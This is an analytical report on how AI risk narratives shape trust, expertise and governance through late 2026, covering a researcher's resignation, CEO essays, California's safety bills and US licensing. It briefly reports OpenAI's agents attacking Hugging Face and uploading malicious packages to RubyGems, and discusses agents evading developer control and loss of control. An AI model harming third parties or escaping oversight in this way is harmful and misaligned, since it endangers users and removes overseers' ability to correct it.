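President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI addressed dangerous future systems alongside fraud, bias, privacy and job losses, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that one concern had crowded out the other. Putting both kinds of protection in one measure also carries a political risk, because a later president can revoke them together, as Donald Trump did when he rescinded the order in 2025.

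## Who is believed about AI's future, and who gains?

An official choosing whether to focus on AI's present or future harms must also decide whose account of the future to believe. She can judge a weather forecaster by how often his predictions come true. Nobody has a comparable record of predicting human extinction, so listeners look for other signs of authority, such as fame, a prize, a job at a leading AI company or a willingness to give up money to speak. These signs often conflict. People who work closely with the most advanced systems usually have a financial stake in them, while people without a stake tend to know less about them.

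### Famous people from other fields

In 2014, the best-known warnings about AI came from people who were famous for other work. That December, the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) described the media as buzzing with concern after comments by the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, and a book on superintelligence by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

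Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, uses the term "expanding experts" for people whose expertise in their own fields is undisputed but whose authority has spread to AI, where their knowledge is questionable. Galanos compiled a chronology of their warnings in the press between 2014 and 2018 and traced the effect on policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. AI experts were largely absent from these debates, and Galanos recommends that governments include them when making policy.

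Famous people's views on AI reached politicians. The chair of a session on AI at the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights opened it by quoting "the late Stephen Hawking". In March 2025 the American senator Ted Cruz asked Musk how real the prospect of killer robots annihilating humanity was. Musk answered "20% likely, maybe 10%", within five to ten years, according to *AI Industry Leaders*, a list of quotations compiled by the campaign group ControlAI. By then Musk owned an AI company, so he knew more about the subject and had more money at stake than in 2014.

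But reaching politicians doesn't always persuade them. In 2018 a House of Lords committee concluded that many of the hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". *Artificial Intelligence?*, a reply from the British think tank The Entrepreneurs Network, countered the idea that only fantasists fear superintelligent machines by naming Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates, and mentioned AI experts only after them.

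AI experts also spoke up in those years. Hawking wrote one of his 2014 warnings with Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook. The World Economic Forum article cited a survey in which the most-cited AI scientists strongly expected machines to match people at most professions this century, though they thought it very hard to say when. An expanding expert may therefore be passing on a view that some specialists share, but listeners can't tell this from the speaker's fame.

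Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about AI's dangers, is famous and knows the field well. In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos places him in a long rivalry between two kinds of AI researcher. Symbolic researchers had lived through "AI winters", when disappointed hopes led funders to withdraw, and they often criticised talk of existential risk. Researchers like Hinton who worked on neural networks, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, used to avoid the label "AI" for fear of raising unrealistic expectations, but returned to it once their methods succeeded. This changed the meaning of "AI expert", and the people who now hold that title mostly come from the neural network side.

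Hinton's Nobel prize has added to his authority. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, a peer who expected colleagues to think he was "off with the fairies" cited the prize and Hinton's reputation as a godfather of AI. The prize is good evidence that Hinton understands neural networks. But any forecast of extinction also depends on how governments, armies and companies will behave once machines are cleverer than people, and the prize is weaker evidence that he can predict that.

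### Two essays by chief executives

People who run AI companies can claim to be closer to the future than anyone else. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compares two essays from autumn 2024, Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Altman's is about 1,000 words and reads like a prophecy, while Amodei's is about ten times as long, includes numbers and caveats, and reads more like a scientific review. Barkett finds the same four rhetorical moves in both.

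| Move | Altman | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaiming a prophet's authority, then using it | Briefly admits that the challenges are serious before promising prosperity | Objects to AI leaders who talk like prophets, then predicts cures for most diseases |
| Making AI seem inevitable | Presents AI as the next in a series of historical ages | Presents AI as speeding up a journey towards democracy that humanity had already begun |
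| Conceding risks without changing the conclusion | Says jobs will change but people won't run out of things to do | Lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve, then predicts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 |
| Making the company seem necessary | Uses "we" for all of humanity and leaves out competitors and investors | Mentions Anthropic only twice |

Barkett thinks the moves reinforce one another. If AI's arrival is as natural as the next age of history, people will have little reason to ask who decided to build it or whether to build it more slowly. If it will also cure diseases and end poverty, anyone who objects has to explain why the sick and the poor should wait. Both men describe a future that people can't reach without companies like theirs, so neither needs to say that his company is indispensable.

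Altman's and Amodei's visions are more alike than Barkett might have expected, given that the two men compete and have very different public styles. He concludes that the similarity comes at least partly from their position, because a company that builds a powerful technology before governments have settled the rules needs the public to see it as a trustworthy guide. He doesn't accuse either man of bad faith or claim that their forecasts are wrong.

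Barkett acknowledges that two essays can't show that other companies talk the same way, and that the similarity might come partly from imitation or market pressures. He also acknowledges that his method examines only the text, so it can't show whether any reader believed it.

Some of Barkett's evidence is weaker than he suggests. Altman never disclaims being a prophet. In the sentence Barkett cites for that move, Altman admits that AI has risks, which fits the third move better. The fourth move is hard for any executive's essay to avoid, since praising his own company would obviously promote it and, on Barkett's reading, leaving it out promotes it more subtly. Marc Andreessen, an investor who doesn't run an AI laboratory, also writes as if progress had a will of its own, so the sense of inevitability may come more from Silicon Valley's habits than from the position of two companies.

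### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

Two years later, a much less powerful insider attracted more attention than either essay. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes his posts at length. He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the end of the decade, and that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't absorbed what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but felt obliged to get there first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

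Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to find one. He added that the risk from present models was low, but he was worried about a future system that could improve itself.

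Coxon made the same distinction on CNN. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that he said there was no risk of extinction "right now". But he also told WIRED that his colleagues regarded the next year or two as "crunch time for humanity". Some coverage lost the distinction between present and future systems. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) complains that the press spent weeks telling people that software had become as aware as a human and was about to kill everyone. If journalists did report that, the mistake was theirs, because neither researcher had said it.

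#### Why this warning spread

Gizmodo expressed astonishment at the reaction, because Coxon admitted he wasn't revealing any secrets. More senior people had issued similar warnings to much smaller audiences. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the view counts. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, saying safety had taken second place to products, his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million in two days. Coxon's passed 100 million within days, and Forlini (2026) put it at over 150 million by 10 September.

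Lichtenberg suggests that the audience had changed more than the argument had. Public opinion had turned against data centres in February and March 2026, and by September 64% of people in one American poll said it wasn't good to build them quickly. Someone already angry about electricity bills may be more willing to believe that AI companies are reckless, even though those bills have no bearing on whether a superintelligence would kill people.

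He also cites the "availability cascade" described by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. This can happen to a true claim as easily as to a false one, so the 150 million views are no evidence that Coxon was more reliable than Sharma.

The OECD's automated monitor of AI harms logged the resignation as an AI incident or hazard, under the heading *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026). A machine wrote the entry, which doesn't represent the OECD's views. A researcher who counted such entries to see whether AI was becoming more dangerous would also be counting warnings that it might.

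Forlini raised a different complaint, that Coxon didn't say what people were supposed to do. Coxon had made two suggestions, but most people who saw his posts could act on neither. He urged researchers at AI companies to call for different conditions, and suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

#### Doubts about the messenger

Coxon's critics quickly questioned his motives. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026), an article on a conservative American site, found it suspicious that he had arranged an exclusive newspaper interview and that three AI safety advocates, including Daniel Kokotajlo, had shared his post within 15 minutes. It also reported that in 2022 he had received a $20,000 scholarship from a foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who funds AI safety work.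 Asked on Fox News whether he had worked with any third parties, Coxon said "Not at all." Townhall conceded that its findings didn't necessarily disprove his claims, and people who share a worry might well repost each other without coordinating.

Townhall also said that by most accounts Coxon had been at Anthropic for less than two months. Coxon told Axios it was four. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, and said he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still had a stake in OpenAI, but that stake would probably lose value if governments restrained both companies, as he wanted.

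His short time at Anthropic matters more for his claim about what he saw there than for his view of the race between AI companies. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead it to do so. His statement that "neither company is acting responsibly" was therefore mainly a judgement of the race, not a report of hidden wrongdoing.

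### What an insider can know

The physicist and science writer Philip Ball accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere but thinks journalists hardly questioned them. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) describes CNN asking Coxon how AI could lead to extinction. Coxon pointed to the recent attack by OpenAI's agents, which newspapers had already reported. Nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger arrived at his figure.

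On 9 September Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", and the presenter could respond only with shock. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that most of the coverage assumed that people who make a technology must know best what it will do. He also quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", lamenting "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

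Ball and Bender have a good point about the forecast, but the posts also contained testimony. Coxon reported what his colleagues believed, and Hubinger reported that Anthropic had no plan for aligning a superintelligence. Both were well placed to know. Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported Coxon's account, so his junior rank hardly matters here.

Hubinger's 10% is a different kind of claim. It depends on how quickly AI improves and whether alignment research succeeds, which he probably understands better than almost anyone. But it also depends on whether a superintelligence could overcome the practical obstacles to killing everyone, and a specialist in epidemics or power grids may know more about those. An interviewer could have asked Hubinger to estimate the probability of each step. His estimates would still have been judgements, but viewers would have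 known which were based on his own work and which were guesses.

Agreement inside a company can also mislead. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* reports that Marks wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. They may worry more because they know more. Or they may have joined Anthropic early because they were already worried, in which case their seniority is less of a reason to believe them.

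The same caution applies to promises. Ball notes that Demis Hassabis, who also has a Nobel prize, dismayed drug developers by forecasting that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so. Hassabis knows a lot about AI, but drugs also have to pass clinical trials, and the people who run those trials know more than he does about why drugs fail.

Press attention can itself become a credential. On their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna discussed how *AI 2027* introduces its writers, and Bender pointed out that Kokotajlo's credentials included a place on a TIME list and an article in the New York Times. An editor who quotes him because of that list makes him more likely to appear on the next one. His forecasting record is a better reason to listen to him.

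Critics of extinction warnings build authority too. In *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) recommended books, articles and films to anxious readers, starting with Bender and Hanna's own book. They argued that people who promise an AI utopia and people who fear an AI apocalypse both believe powerful, autonomous AI is inevitable. Commenting on the list, Downes (2026) thought people should probably read the works, but warned that the list also steers them towards a fixed set of authorities and urged them to read more widely.

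### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Bender and many other critics argue that AI companies profit from talk of extinction. The companies could benefit in several ways, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

The simplest benefit is publicity, since a product that might end civilisation must be very powerful. Bender told the BBC in May 2026 that such warnings were "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). The writer Cory Doctorow argues that the warnings are really aimed at investors, who buy shares because of what they think AI will do. *Centaurs or Idols?*, a review of his book in Insights, summarises his view that talk of catastrophe advertises products that don't otherwise live up to their reputation.

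The timing made this somewhat plausible. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, told the BBC that some of the messaging in September could be "PR and marketing", because both companies were close to selling shares to the public. Anthropic's shares were trading by 20 November, when Focal News' *UW's Emily Bender* (2026) reported Bender's latest criticism. The warnings evidently didn't stop the sale, but that doesn't show they helped it, and nobody seems to have measured whether they raised or lowered the share price.

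Coxon's posts would have been odd advertising, since he told customers and investors that Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly, and its own head of alignment science added that the company had no plan for the central problem. Tutton found that biotechnology companies can issue gloomy statements while raising money, but companies usually choose the wording of such statements themselves. Anthropic declined to comment on the posts.

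#### Rules that favour the leaders

Companies might also warn of catastrophe to get rules that hold back their competitors. A fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If every developer had to pay $10 million a year for safety audits, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it, while one with $50 million would spend 20%. *Las advertencias de extinción de la IA dominan los titulares*, a Fox News column published in Spanish by Formosa Deportiva, mentions critics who think Anthropic and OpenAI want regulation to preserve their lead. It also reports that David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump, told the two companies to stop pretending that their motives for slowing down were purely altruistic.

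Developers' requests for regulation carry weight. In a House of Lords exchange published by Westminster Brief, a peer argued for tighter rules partly because many developers had repeatedly asked for them.

However, this charge is hard to combine with Doctorow's, since in the review's account AI founders talk about catastrophe but refuse regulation. The companies also differ over regulation. In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a Californian bill that required large AI developers to publish their safety plans. OpenAI had opposed an earlier Californian bill on catastrophic risk, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, although Altman had signed the extinction statement in 2023. The vetoed bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have spared most smaller competitors. If OpenAI's warnings were meant to bring about rules that burdened its rivals, opposing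 this bill was consistent with that aim, but the warnings had helped create support for the bill.

People who dismiss the warnings can have interests too. Sacks and Andreessen are both investors in AI and may lose money if governments slow it down. Amodei, for his part, might gain from safety rules that Anthropic could meet more easily than its competitors. All three may believe what they say.

#### The guardian's role

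A company that says AI is extremely dangerous, and that it is more careful than its rivals, gives people a reason to want it in the lead. This benefit is less direct than money, but the evidence for it is the strongest. Coxon said his colleagues at Anthropic justified their work to themselves this way. He told Axios that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pushing ahead. His account is first-hand evidence that people can sincerely warn about AI and also use the danger as a reason to build it.

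Amodei's response shows how a company can turn criticism into support for its own position. According to the Fox News column, he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and that Coxon had been criticising the dynamics of the whole industry, not Anthropic. Coxon did criticise the race, but he also wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Amodei's response resembles the third move in Barkett's table, in which an executive concedes a risk and carries on.

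#### Warnings from people with less to gain

Those who attribute the warnings to the companies' self-interest also have to account for warnings from outside the companies. Bostrom's book and Hawking's comments appeared in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Ball says the industry has imposed the story of AI destroying humanity, but he mentions these earlier warnings himself. The industry didn't invent the story, though it may have made the story more prominent.

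Academics such as Stuart Russell have no AI model to sell, though they may gain readers, research grants or influence. People who leave AI companies often give something up, but the loss is sometimes brief. Ilya Sutskever resigned from OpenAI amid disputes over safety and then founded Safe Superintelligence Inc, which has raised billions of dollars. Coxon's departure is therefore a better sign of sincerity than Sutskever's, at least until Coxon's next job is known.

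Many people who still work in the AI industry have asked for outside limits on it. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow the most advanced AI development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. A slowdown might reduce the value of the signatories' shares. But the signatories included co-founders of Anthropic, so critics could still see the letter as an attempt to set the terms of regulation.

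Some people believe the warnings but distrust the companies. In Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely accepts that AI poses existential risks and concludes that managing them will mean challenging the industry's concentrated power. Following his advice would do little to benefit the companies. A motive for giving a warning can be a reason to check it more carefully, but it doesn't make the warning false.

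### People who are rarely asked

The arguments of September 2026 were mostly among people who build AI, people who study it and politicians in rich countries. Galanos wants researchers to look for "invisible actors", whom others push aside while a technology takes shape.

Barkett finds that poorer countries are prominent in the two executives' essays, but only as places that AI will help. Amodei suggests that AI could raise incomes in sub-Saharan Africa to China's current level within a decade. Neither essay includes a role for people in these countries in deciding what companies should build or which risks are worth taking. A farmer in Malawi might gladly accept Amodei's future, or she might prefer a slower one in which her own government had more control, a preference the essays don't allow for.

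In Nautilus' *Essential Reading in an Era of AI Doomsaying*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor recommends *Imagining AI*, a collection of essays edited by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal. It covers ideas about AI from Africa, Latin America, Asia and Europe, including the traditions of indigenous peoples who were told that the future had no place for them and who survived. For them, the end of a world has partly happened already, so a warning of catastrophe may sound less new than it does to people in San Francisco.

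Workers know things about AI that its developers may not. A delivery driver can describe how software monitors her route and what happens when the software makes a mistake. In October 2025 the newsletter of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 publicised a DAIR report on how Amazon monitors and punishes its drivers. The drivers' evidence is about the present. It can help people judge promises that AI will make work easier, and whether companies will look after people who have little power over them, but it is of little use in judging whether a superintelligence would escape control.

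Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has "real and dangerous" consequences* complains that people who object to a new technology are often heard only once its harms are too obvious to ignore. This may be partly because journalists treat every question about AI's future as a request for a prediction, and so ask whoever seems best at predicting. Hubinger is a sensible person to ask whether alignment research is on track, but he has no more authority than the driver or the farmer on how much risk other people should have to accept in exchange for faster cures.

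## How have these stories made AI governance political?

How much risk people should accept for faster cures is a political question, and governments began answering it years before the arguments of 2026, in national AI strategies. In these documents, a government describes the future it expects, says what the country should do about it and often promises money. Bareis and Katzenbach (2021), in *Talking AI into Being*, compared 14 of them from China, the United States, France and Germany, most published in 2017 and 2018.

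### The first official stories

The story was much the same in all four countries. It held that AI was arriving whatever anyone did. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, said in 2018 that the revolution was "happening today". A country that hesitated would lose because, as German officials wrote, "the fast beat the slow". Nobody could tell how it would turn out, so the country needed its leaders to take charge.

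Bareis and Katzenbach think the end of this story fits badly with the beginning. If AI is an overwhelming force, it is hard to see what a president can do about it. The two ideas can be reconciled if a president can't stop AI but can influence how the country adopts it. But that leaves citizens to discuss only how their country should adopt AI, when some might prefer to discuss whether it should.

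The countries wanted different things from AI. German officials stressed manufacturing and constitutional values, while the French wanted better medicine and cleaner transport. The Trump administration promised to remove obstacles to American industry. Chinese planners hoped AI would detect changes in the mood of groups early enough to help keep society stable. These visions fit the term "sociotechnical imaginaries" better than any manifesto does, because states backed them with money and institutions.

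Bareis and Katzenbach worry most about government funding. A government that has promised to lead the world in AI has to show results, and the companies and universities it funds make plans that depend on more funding. This is van Lente's promise-requirement cycle, backed by public money. They suggest only that it might lock countries into a path, which is sensibly cautious, since they studied documents and didn't track the spending.

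The drama in these documents seems deliberate. For *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026) analysed 22 European strategies and observed three drafting committees over six months. The drafters were writing for the public as well as for officials, and the strategies contrasted fear with hope to make action seem urgent. The researchers could not measure whether readers felt that fear, hope or urgency.

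### 2023: extinction enters official language

The main fear in the early strategies was of falling behind. In her *2023 State of the Union Address*, Ursula von der Leyen (2023) raised a greater fear by quoting the extinction statement to the European Parliament. She added that AI was advancing faster than its developers had expected, which left a "narrowing window of opportunity" to guide it.

Her remedies would have made sense without any risk of extinction. She asked legislators to finish the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed two years before the statement. She wanted a global panel like the one that summarises climate science for governments, with seats for scientists, technology companies and independent experts. She discussed AI in a part of the speech about making life easier for business, which helps explain why her response to a possible extinction risk included opening Europe's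 supercomputers to AI start-ups. The only thing she wanted from AI companies straight away was a voluntary promise to follow the Act's principles before it took effect.

Seven weeks later, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. The governments wrote of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", including harm from systems that escape human control, but avoided the word "extinction". They also listed fairness, bias and privacy, and affirmed the "necessity and urgency" of dealing with these. But they treated the risks of the most advanced models as more pressing, calling it "especially urgent" to understand them.

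The governments' declaration was clearer about duties than the extinction statement, which did not name anyone as responsible. It says companies at the frontier of AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" to make their systems safe, through testing and other measures. But the governments only "encourage" companies to be open about their plans, so a company that ignored the declaration would have broken no rule.

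### California's two bills

Legislators in California then tried to write that responsibility into law. Their bill, SB 1047, applied to models that cost at least $100 million and took more than 10^26 calculations to train, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The bill also put duties on the firms that supply computing power, which the pause letter had left out.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he drew on several stories about AI. He agreed with the bill's author that California couldn't wait for "a major catastrophe" before acting. But he objected that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, as critics of AI's present harms might. He also worried about holding back innovation that served the public good, as a believer in abundance would.

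Newsom's main argument was that size is a poor measure of danger. A small, specialised model might be as dangerous as a large one, so a law about large models could give the public "a false sense of security". This is a fair point about which models a law should cover, but a weaker reason for having no law, since regulating no models would be no safer than regulating only the large ones. His other objection, that the bill would burden even the simplest uses of a large model, is a better argument for a veto because it is about the drawbacks of the law itself.

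The bill's backers included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the group that had organised the extinction statement, as well as Encode Justice, a youth group, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic security. Both they and Governor Newsom pointed out that 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies were in California. Newsom cited the figure to show how well the state was doing, while the groups, in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), took it to mean that the veto was a setback for the whole world.

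Exactly a year later, Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53. A summary by the law firm Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), calls it the first American law on the safety of frontier AI. The table draws on Newsom's message and the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) for the older bill, and on the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) for the newer one.

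| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | Signed 29 September 2025 |
| Safety plans | Developers submit them to the attorney general | Large developers publish them online |
| Ability to switch a model off | Required | Not required |
| Penalties | Liability if a model causes harm or an imminent threat | Civil penalties for breaking the law's own rules |
| Who oversees it | A new Board of Frontier Models | Mainly the existing Office of Emergency Services |

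SB 53 turns the fear of losing control of AI into a definition officials can administer. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or "evading the control" of its developer or user. The definition is usable because fifty deaths is closer to the scale of a plane crash than to human extinction, and a state agency has some idea of how to handle a disaster of that size.

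Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They have to explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Any frontier developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But the legislators defined such incidents narrowly. The attack on Hugging Face killed and injured nobody, so it would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could disagree about whether the attack meets that test.

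### From safety to security

Between the two bills, the international mood changed. In February 2025 France and India hosted the successor to the Bletchley summit in Paris. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), circulated just before the meeting, does not mention catastrophe. Its first listed priority is to make AI more accessible, and it also covers jobs and AI's energy use. At Bletchley, governments had reserved their strongest language about urgency for the most advanced models, but in Paris they spoke of the "need and urgency" of narrowing inequalities and helping developing countries build their own AI. The statement has only a short paragraph on safety, which mostly praises earlier summits.

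This was closer to what DAIR and AlgorithmWatch had asked for, though much of it was also about economic growth. Business Standard (2025) reported that 58 countries signed, along with the European Union and the African Union. The United States and Britain refused to sign.

Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle (2025), the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected its work on risks such as chemical weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, stated that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It also announced a partnership with Anthropic to look for economic opportunities. Fortune (2025) saw the change as part of a wider turn against caution about AI.

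The change from "safety" to "security" also suggests a different culprit, an enemy rather than a manufacturer who should have checked a faulty product. Kyle spoke of protecting citizens from people who would use AI against Britain's institutions and way of life. He insisted that the institute's work wouldn't change, and in some respects it didn't. In a statement ten days later, recorded by Parallel Parliament (2025), a minister still warned that risks might come "from the models themselves", and the institute went on to set up The Alignment Project.

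People worried about discrimination lost out. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who feared that a whole range of harms would go unaddressed. A minister keen on growth and national security made the change when governments were saying less about extinction, though the result looks like the crowding out that critics of extinction warnings had predicted.

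Europe addressed concerns from more of these stories together. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (July 2025) explains how companies can meet the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Independent experts drafted it with advice from more than a thousand companies, researchers and campaigners. One chapter covers copyright, a concern of the artists in DAIR's story. Another applies only to the most powerful models and requires their developers to assess risks including loss of control.

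Signing is voluntary, but the Act also binds companies that don't sign. Meta refused to sign. Companies can also sign some chapters and not others, so they can commit to preventing catastrophes without making commitments to artists on copyright. Elon Musk's xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not the ones on copyright and transparency.

### A voluntary scheme in Washington

In June 2026 an American executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine leading AI models up to 30 days before their release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement, and on paper it obliged nobody to take part.

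On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of one of its own models at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. That seems right, because a company that has seen a competitor lose its best products for nearly three weeks has a strong reason to cooperate voluntarily.

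Governments normally use export controls to keep sensitive technology away from foreign rivals, so the controls fit the story of a race between states. Here they restrained one of the leading American companies in that race. The Commerce Department had shown that it could switch a model off, as MIRI wanted governments to be able to do, but there was no treaty, and the public had no agreed rules for judging the decision. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials still wouldn't explain how the scheme worked.

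### Autumn 2026

By September, politicians could point to incidents as well as forecasts. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) compared that summer's disclosures to cockroaches, because anyone who sees one should expect more. OpenAI's agents had also got into RubyGems, a store of code that programmers across the industry rely on. Security researchers said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages there, while OpenAI called the agents' actions "benign". Futrelle wrote that Jacob Coxon's resignation had then set off new demands for action in Washington.

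#### A bill to ban superintelligence

That month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill hadn't become law by early December, but it brought MIRI's story into Congress more directly than any other proposal since 2023. In that story, developers are responsible for stopping and the government is responsible for making sure they do.

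The bill would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits. A ban may come too late if legislators wait until a superintelligence exists, so they have to describe earlier systems, and their description may cover AI that people already use. The libertarian magazine Reason made this objection in the title of its November article, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. The objection has merit, but the drafters could narrow the list of traits without giving up the ban. Casar has since said that his priority for the next Congress is a smaller measure against AI that builds better AI. Sanders, by contrast, called AI a "national emergency" in early December, Newsweek reported.

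#### Is a slowdown an illegal agreement?

Also in September, people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, they alleged that the companies' leaders had broken competition law by publicly supporting slower development. Their claim matches Andreessen's story, in which delay is the harm and customers are among its victims. The plaintiffs are also using the executives' warnings about the future, which were meant to persuade governments, as evidence in court.

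American law lets a company slow down on its own, but competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust rules. This makes the race harder to escape, since agreeing to slow down together is the obvious way out. The law forbids such deals for good reason, because companies that agree to make less can usually charge more. A judge can't easily tell whether rivals agreed to slow down to protect humanity or to raise their profits.

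Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Sam Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published *AI & Antitrust*, in which most of the antitrust experts it questioned opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that slowed every company down would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule rather than making a deal with each other. The subscribers' suit is therefore an argument for leaving the decision to Congress, though the subscribers may not have intended that.

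#### Who should make decisions?

On 25 November Axios reported, in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. It also cited earlier remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains its models not to undermine human oversight.

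Amodei told Newsweek it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

His distinction works well for a car but less well for a benefits office. Deciding whether one family qualifies for help is a task, but if an AI decides every claim in the country and officials stop checking because it is usually right, the AI has in effect taken over a part of government. This is the gradual loss that Kulveit and colleagues described, and promising that AI will stay subject to democracy leaves open which of these tasks people should keep.

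The executives may have supported human control so eagerly partly because they were rivals, and each could present his own company as the one people can trust. Still, they were arguing in public about who should govern, a question once left to philosophers and novelists.

### Has AI become a political issue?

The evidence is mixed when judged by De Wilde and colleagues' three components of politicisation. The clearest change is expansion, meaning that more kinds of people take part. In 2023, most of the prominent voices were researchers, executives and a few heads of government. By late 2026, they included state attorneys general, members of Congress with their own bills, employees petitioning against their employers' AI race, campaign donors, and chatbot subscribers represented by a lawyer. California had also sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

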